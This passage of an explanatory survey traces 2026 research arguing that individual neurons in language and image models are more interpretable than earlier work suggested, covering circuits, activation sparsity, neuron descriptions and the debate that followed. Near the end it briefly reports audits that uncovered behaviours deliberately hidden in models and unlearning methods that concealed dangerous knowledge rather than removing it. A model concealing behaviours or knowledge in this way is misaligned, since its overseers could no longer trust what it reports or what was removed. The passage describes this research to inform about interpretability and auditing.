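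AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may have concepts that players lack. Been Kim, who had developed concept activation vectors for ideas such as "striped", worked with Lisa Schut and others to find such concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025), they used an optimisation method to extract directions from the program's activations without deciding beforehand what the directions should mean. According to *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the directions came from contrasting pairs of examples. The researchers kept concepts that seemed both new and teachable.

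They then found positions that illustrated each concept and showed four grandmasters how AlphaZero played them. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four got better at solving positions that involved the concepts. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with this kind of position.

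People cannot see the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, but they seem to have been merely unfamiliar with AlphaZero's concepts. By learning to use these concepts, the grandmasters may have brought them partway to being human concepts in Freiesleben's sense, even if the grandmasters had no words for what they had learned.

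## The return to single neurons (2026)

The emotion concepts in Claude and the chess concepts in AlphaZero were directions, and by 2025 many researchers had stopped looking for concepts in the single neurons of language models. In 2026 three groups looked again and reported that these neurons are much easier to interpret than the results of 2023 had suggested. Newer models and better tools explain some of the difference. The new studies also concentrate on a neuron's strongest activations and their effects on the network, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked whether everything that activates a neuron has something in common.

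### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is the set of parts that a network uses for a particular task. Researchers had preferred SAE features to neurons partly because circuits seemed to need far fewer features than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier comparisons had used the wrong numbers to represent neurons.

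In a transformer, each layer of neurons reads the residual stream and adds a vector back to it:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and wⱼ is its output vector, which is the same for every input. Earlier comparisons had treated the components of this sum as the neurons. But each component mixes contributions from the whole layer, and the architecture gives no reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own. The 768 numbers from BERT that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested had the same drawback. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations aⱼ.

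They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Each sentence had a counterpart in which the subject changed between singular and plural. The researchers ranked neurons by

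attribution = (activation in the sentence − activation in the counterpart) × ∂m/∂a

They calculated the gradient in a copy of the model whose nonlinear steps they had replaced with linear approximations. They then kept the top-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and scored the circuit in the original model:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

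completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 for nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

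About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, about as few as with SAE features. Even with an older attribution method, circuits of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of layer outputs.

The result removes one practical reason for preferring SAE features. It is weaker evidence that neurons are the network's true units, because SAEs were not a demanding standard. They had often missed known features and had beaten partly random baselines by small margins. A small circuit also does not show that each of its neurons means "plural".

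To look for evidence about meaning, the researchers used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied using extracted features. Their method picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. From these they selected 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. They then scaled the activations of each group up or down. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the one for the general idea of a state altered the model's top answer.

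The descriptions fit these groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group promotes or responds to words ending in "un". The groups are therefore better evidence for the claim about directions, or at least about small sets of neurons, than for the claim that Dallas has its own neuron.

One neuron comes closer to what Freiesleben had asked for. According to its automatically generated description, it activates on the word "is" when the word refers to state capitals. By scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The neuron has a describable trigger and a matching effect on the answer, so it meets both of Freiesleben's conditions fairly well for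 this kind of question.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Much of the early evidence against readable neurons came from image networks. Nick Cammarata, who helped produce that evidence, co-wrote *Zoom In* at OpenAI and later joined Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay he calls a working hypothesis, that he and Olah had misread both of the cases they had found troubling.

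The first was the neuron that responded to cats and to the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, gives the new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If so, the neuron has one meaning, but it is neither "cat" nor "car". That would support the idea that neurons are interpretable more than the idea that they match familiar objects. It would not explain why the images computed to activate the neuron contained eyes, whiskers and shiny car fronts, which is much more detail than a V. A neuron that detected only the V shape should also respond to a V on a road sign.

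The second case was the car detector whose output went to a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had taken this for superposition. If they had been right, some later neuron would have to recover "car" from the combination, but Cammarata reports that none does. Without one, the circuit is no longer evidence of superposition, and he now regards it as ordinary generalisation and composition. He and Olah had seen only this one example, and he knows of no other published one. The toy models and the results from language models do not depend on this circuit.

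Cammarata also retrained the network, InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, which he now attributes to weak tools and to architectural flaws that made the later layers "overflow". He kept the network's size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret.

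Cammarata then trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. If a network starts to combine unrelated features when it runs out of neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons with mixed meanings. He found networks of all sizes broadly legible. In a small network, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

These experiments are the essay's best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, because they separate the effects of the architecture from those of a shortage of neurons. They also fit Bau and colleagues' finding that details of training can change how many concepts have their own neurons, although batch normalisation, the common improvement Bau and colleagues tested, had the opposite effect. But the figure of 99–100% depends on what counts as easy to interpret. An image classifier's last hidden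 layer is also a favourable place to look for interpretable neurons, since it feeds output neurons that stand for named categories.

### Neurons that branch as they grow

Cammarata has another explanation for neurons that still seem to have several unrelated meanings, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins with one pattern and extends to related ones, then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and finally to the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain "iy", so a researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

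Under the superposition hypothesis, a network combines features because they do not interfere, and many other combinations would have worked almost as well. Under recursive generalization, by contrast, each new meaning is close to one the neuron already had, so the steps between them should be visible during training. Cammarata reports seeing such steps everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too were gaining meanings close to the ones they already had.

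Watching neurons develop is a better test than examining finished ones, but people can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. A stricter test would ask judges to rate real pairs of meanings mixed with random pairs, without knowing which were which. Explaining how a neuron acquired its meanings also doesn't reduce them to one. Someone who knows only that the neuron fired can't tell whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself", so by Browne and Swift's standard the neuron correlates imperfectly with either.

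Bricken and colleagues had shown a third possible explanation, that training can give one neuron two unrelated meanings simply because this lowers the loss. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating polysemantic neurons with superposition. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, features could still overlap elsewhere in the network.

For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counts "poles" instead of neurons, because the neurons of most recent language models can be strongly active in two ways. Each has two sets of weights, g and u, and its activation is

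a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate. If g · x is 4, the first factor is 3.93, and the activation is 7.9 if u · x is 2 and −7.9 if it is −2. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is within 0.15 of zero for either value of u · x. The neuron's two poles are the two signs of its activation. A strong positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a strong negative one subtracts it.

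| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023 the median neuron in a small model had scored 0 out of 14, and OpenAI's project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures do not measure the same thing. They count positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron with a different meaning for each counts as two successes. They also depend on the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Jermyn's 2023 ratings had covered the whole range of activations.

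The method can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimated that closer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He asks readers to treat any single score as a rough indication, and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a number.

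### Keeping only the strongest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion study published in November, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. A separate shared expert processes every token.

Cammarata and the other researchers listed three ways neurons could have turned out to be the wrong unit of analysis. Single neurons might have no identifiable role of their own. They might respond strongly to text too varied for any short description to cover. Or it might be impossible to describe them precisely enough to predict when they fire.

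They first tested how many activations the model needs by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's influence comes mostly from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly answers an objection to neurons that dates from the Monarch butterfly example, where most of the weaker activations had nothing to do with butterflies. If the model hardly uses a neuron's weak activations, a description that fails to cover them misses little of the neuron's role.

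inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have no experts and use every neuron on every token. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, from Google, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

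| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The dense models had to keep a much larger share than the 7.8% that sufficed in the experts of the mixture-of-experts model, so the first result is less typical than it looks. The 7.8% also excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when the shared expert is included, or 12% when all the active neurons are ranked together.

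The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, the expert's neurons will respond to similar things whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the router receives.

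A model could need 286,000 neurons for one token and still have a good description for each of them, so none of this shows that the neurons lack meanings. But it does mean that the explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is clear. Arora and colleagues' circuit needed only 200 neurons because it had to account for one grammatical choice, not everything the model predicts.

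### Describing what neurons do

To find out what the strong activations are for, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons used it. They then grouped activations with similar causes and uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

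Tigges and colleagues define a mode by its function within the network and treat similarity of meaning as secondary, so two topics count as one mode if the network handles both in the same way. This suits their aim of explaining computation, but a neuron with one mode could still have a clear role that English has no words for, like the hidden neurons in Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry detector. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a few functions cover each neuron's important activations, which is a weaker claim than that each neuron means one thing. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

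They had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions in ordinary language, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that had read the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired.
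- A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Passages about Utah would better test whether the description is precise. The test of writing new text is harder to pass by accident, because the description has to identify what drives the neuron, not just summarise known examples. The repair test is the most informative of the three for Freiesleben's definition, because it checks in one step whether the description captures when the neuron fires and whether the model uses those activations.

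High scores alone do not show that neurons are more meaningful than other directions, since random directions had also looked meaningful and partly random SAEs had also scored well. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines in their analysis of modes, as Bau and colleagues had done for AlexNet. The 95% score compares one kind of text with another, so it does not show whether neurons do better than other directions.

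### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic proposed judging a neuron by its effect on the output instead of by the text that activates it. Each neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they translated these vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens, much as Gurnee and colleagues had done for whole activation vectors.

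One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description based on when it activates does not mention John. This suggests that some of the low scores for neuron descriptions, including those that Huang and colleagues tested, may have come from describing neurons by their inputs instead of their outputs.

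Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure depends on accepting "John" as one concept. The two Johns share only a name, so the neuron seems to represent a word. People can still name what it represents, but a word is less abstract than the concept of spiders, which CLIP's neuron responded to in photographs, drawings and text. A readout made of words is also likely to favour concepts that have a word.

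Two other objections to neurons concerned the network as a whole. The first was that a network represents the same concept differently in each layer, so neurons in different layers couldn't be interpreted in the same terms. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. This turned out to be correct, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can have a distributed code whose parts are readable, like the code for a red circle in the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes.

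In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose each neuron by reading the passages that activate it most, its automatic description and the words it promotes, so they needed no extra training or labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

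Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove dangerous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide it instead.

These tests measure usefulness, and Korznikov and colleagues had shown that even nearly random directions can be useful for editing. The steering result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because Shone and Dunlap picked each neuron for its apparent meaning, and the neuron's vector came from the model's own training. The result suggests that the descriptions are at least accurate enough to act on.

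### Superposition between the layers

A neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream, so the neuron claim and the direction claim can both be true of different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) defends a view of this kind in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She thinks something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, at least in models that are well trained and close to full capacity. A model with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

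She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, because features would interfere in the neurons as well as in the stream.
- The residual stream has much more need for compression.
- A network could spend part of its capacity on correcting the errors, but this would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking down a language model's parameters, finds fewer active parts in the layers of neurons than there are neurons.

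In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all of them write to the same residual stream. The stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap. The neurons' activations are not forced to overlap in the same way, because each layer has its own set of neurons.

The second reason is therefore strong, although overlapping vectors, which superposition requires, do not prove that the stream holds more features than dimensions. The fourth reason is weaker because a tool that finds few parts may have missed rare ones, as SAEs did in tests on artificial data with known features.

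Overlap in the stream matters even if every neuron has a clear meaning. A researcher reading a circuit from the weights has to know how strongly one neuron affects a later one. That depends on how closely the first neuron's output vector aligns with the second neuron's input weights. In 4,096 dimensions, even two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so nearly every pair of neurons will have some connection.

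In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections of this sort between features in a one-layer transformer. They define an interference weight as a connection that passes through the residual stream and is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Such a weight can be large even if the two features are never active together, in which case it appears to have a function that does not exist.

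In the introduction to their August 2026 paper, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic still assume that neurons are polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on context. Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, questioned that assumption three months later. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests. A neuron that always promotes "John" can take part in a computation about software and in another about the Gospels, which Turner and colleagues would describe as several features and Shone and Dunlap as one output.

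### The reception

The essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a longer summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports objections from three others. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

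Potts's first point was fairer in October than it is now, since the two November studies added experiments on language models. Hilton's figure and the audit's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The audit estimates how many poles have one main job. Hilton's figure is about how much of the model's workings people understand, including how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce each word. A complete list of what each neuron does would leave much of that unexplained. Cammarata accepts some of this, telling MIT Technology Review that the news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

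Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to results from outside the company. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, published their findings on circuits before the essay appeared. Their study and Shone and Dunlap's both used Llama models that others can download and test. But neither group repeated the audit, so the figure of 90% still depends on Goodfire's judgement of what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans to test the figure with a separate labelling study.

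The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of judge. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to understand networks largely to predict their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail in those situations, as the song-meaning description of BERT's neuron 221 failed on text from outside Quora.

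The post proposes testing the new methods on several kinds of text, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests judging any explanation of a model's internals by whether it predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.
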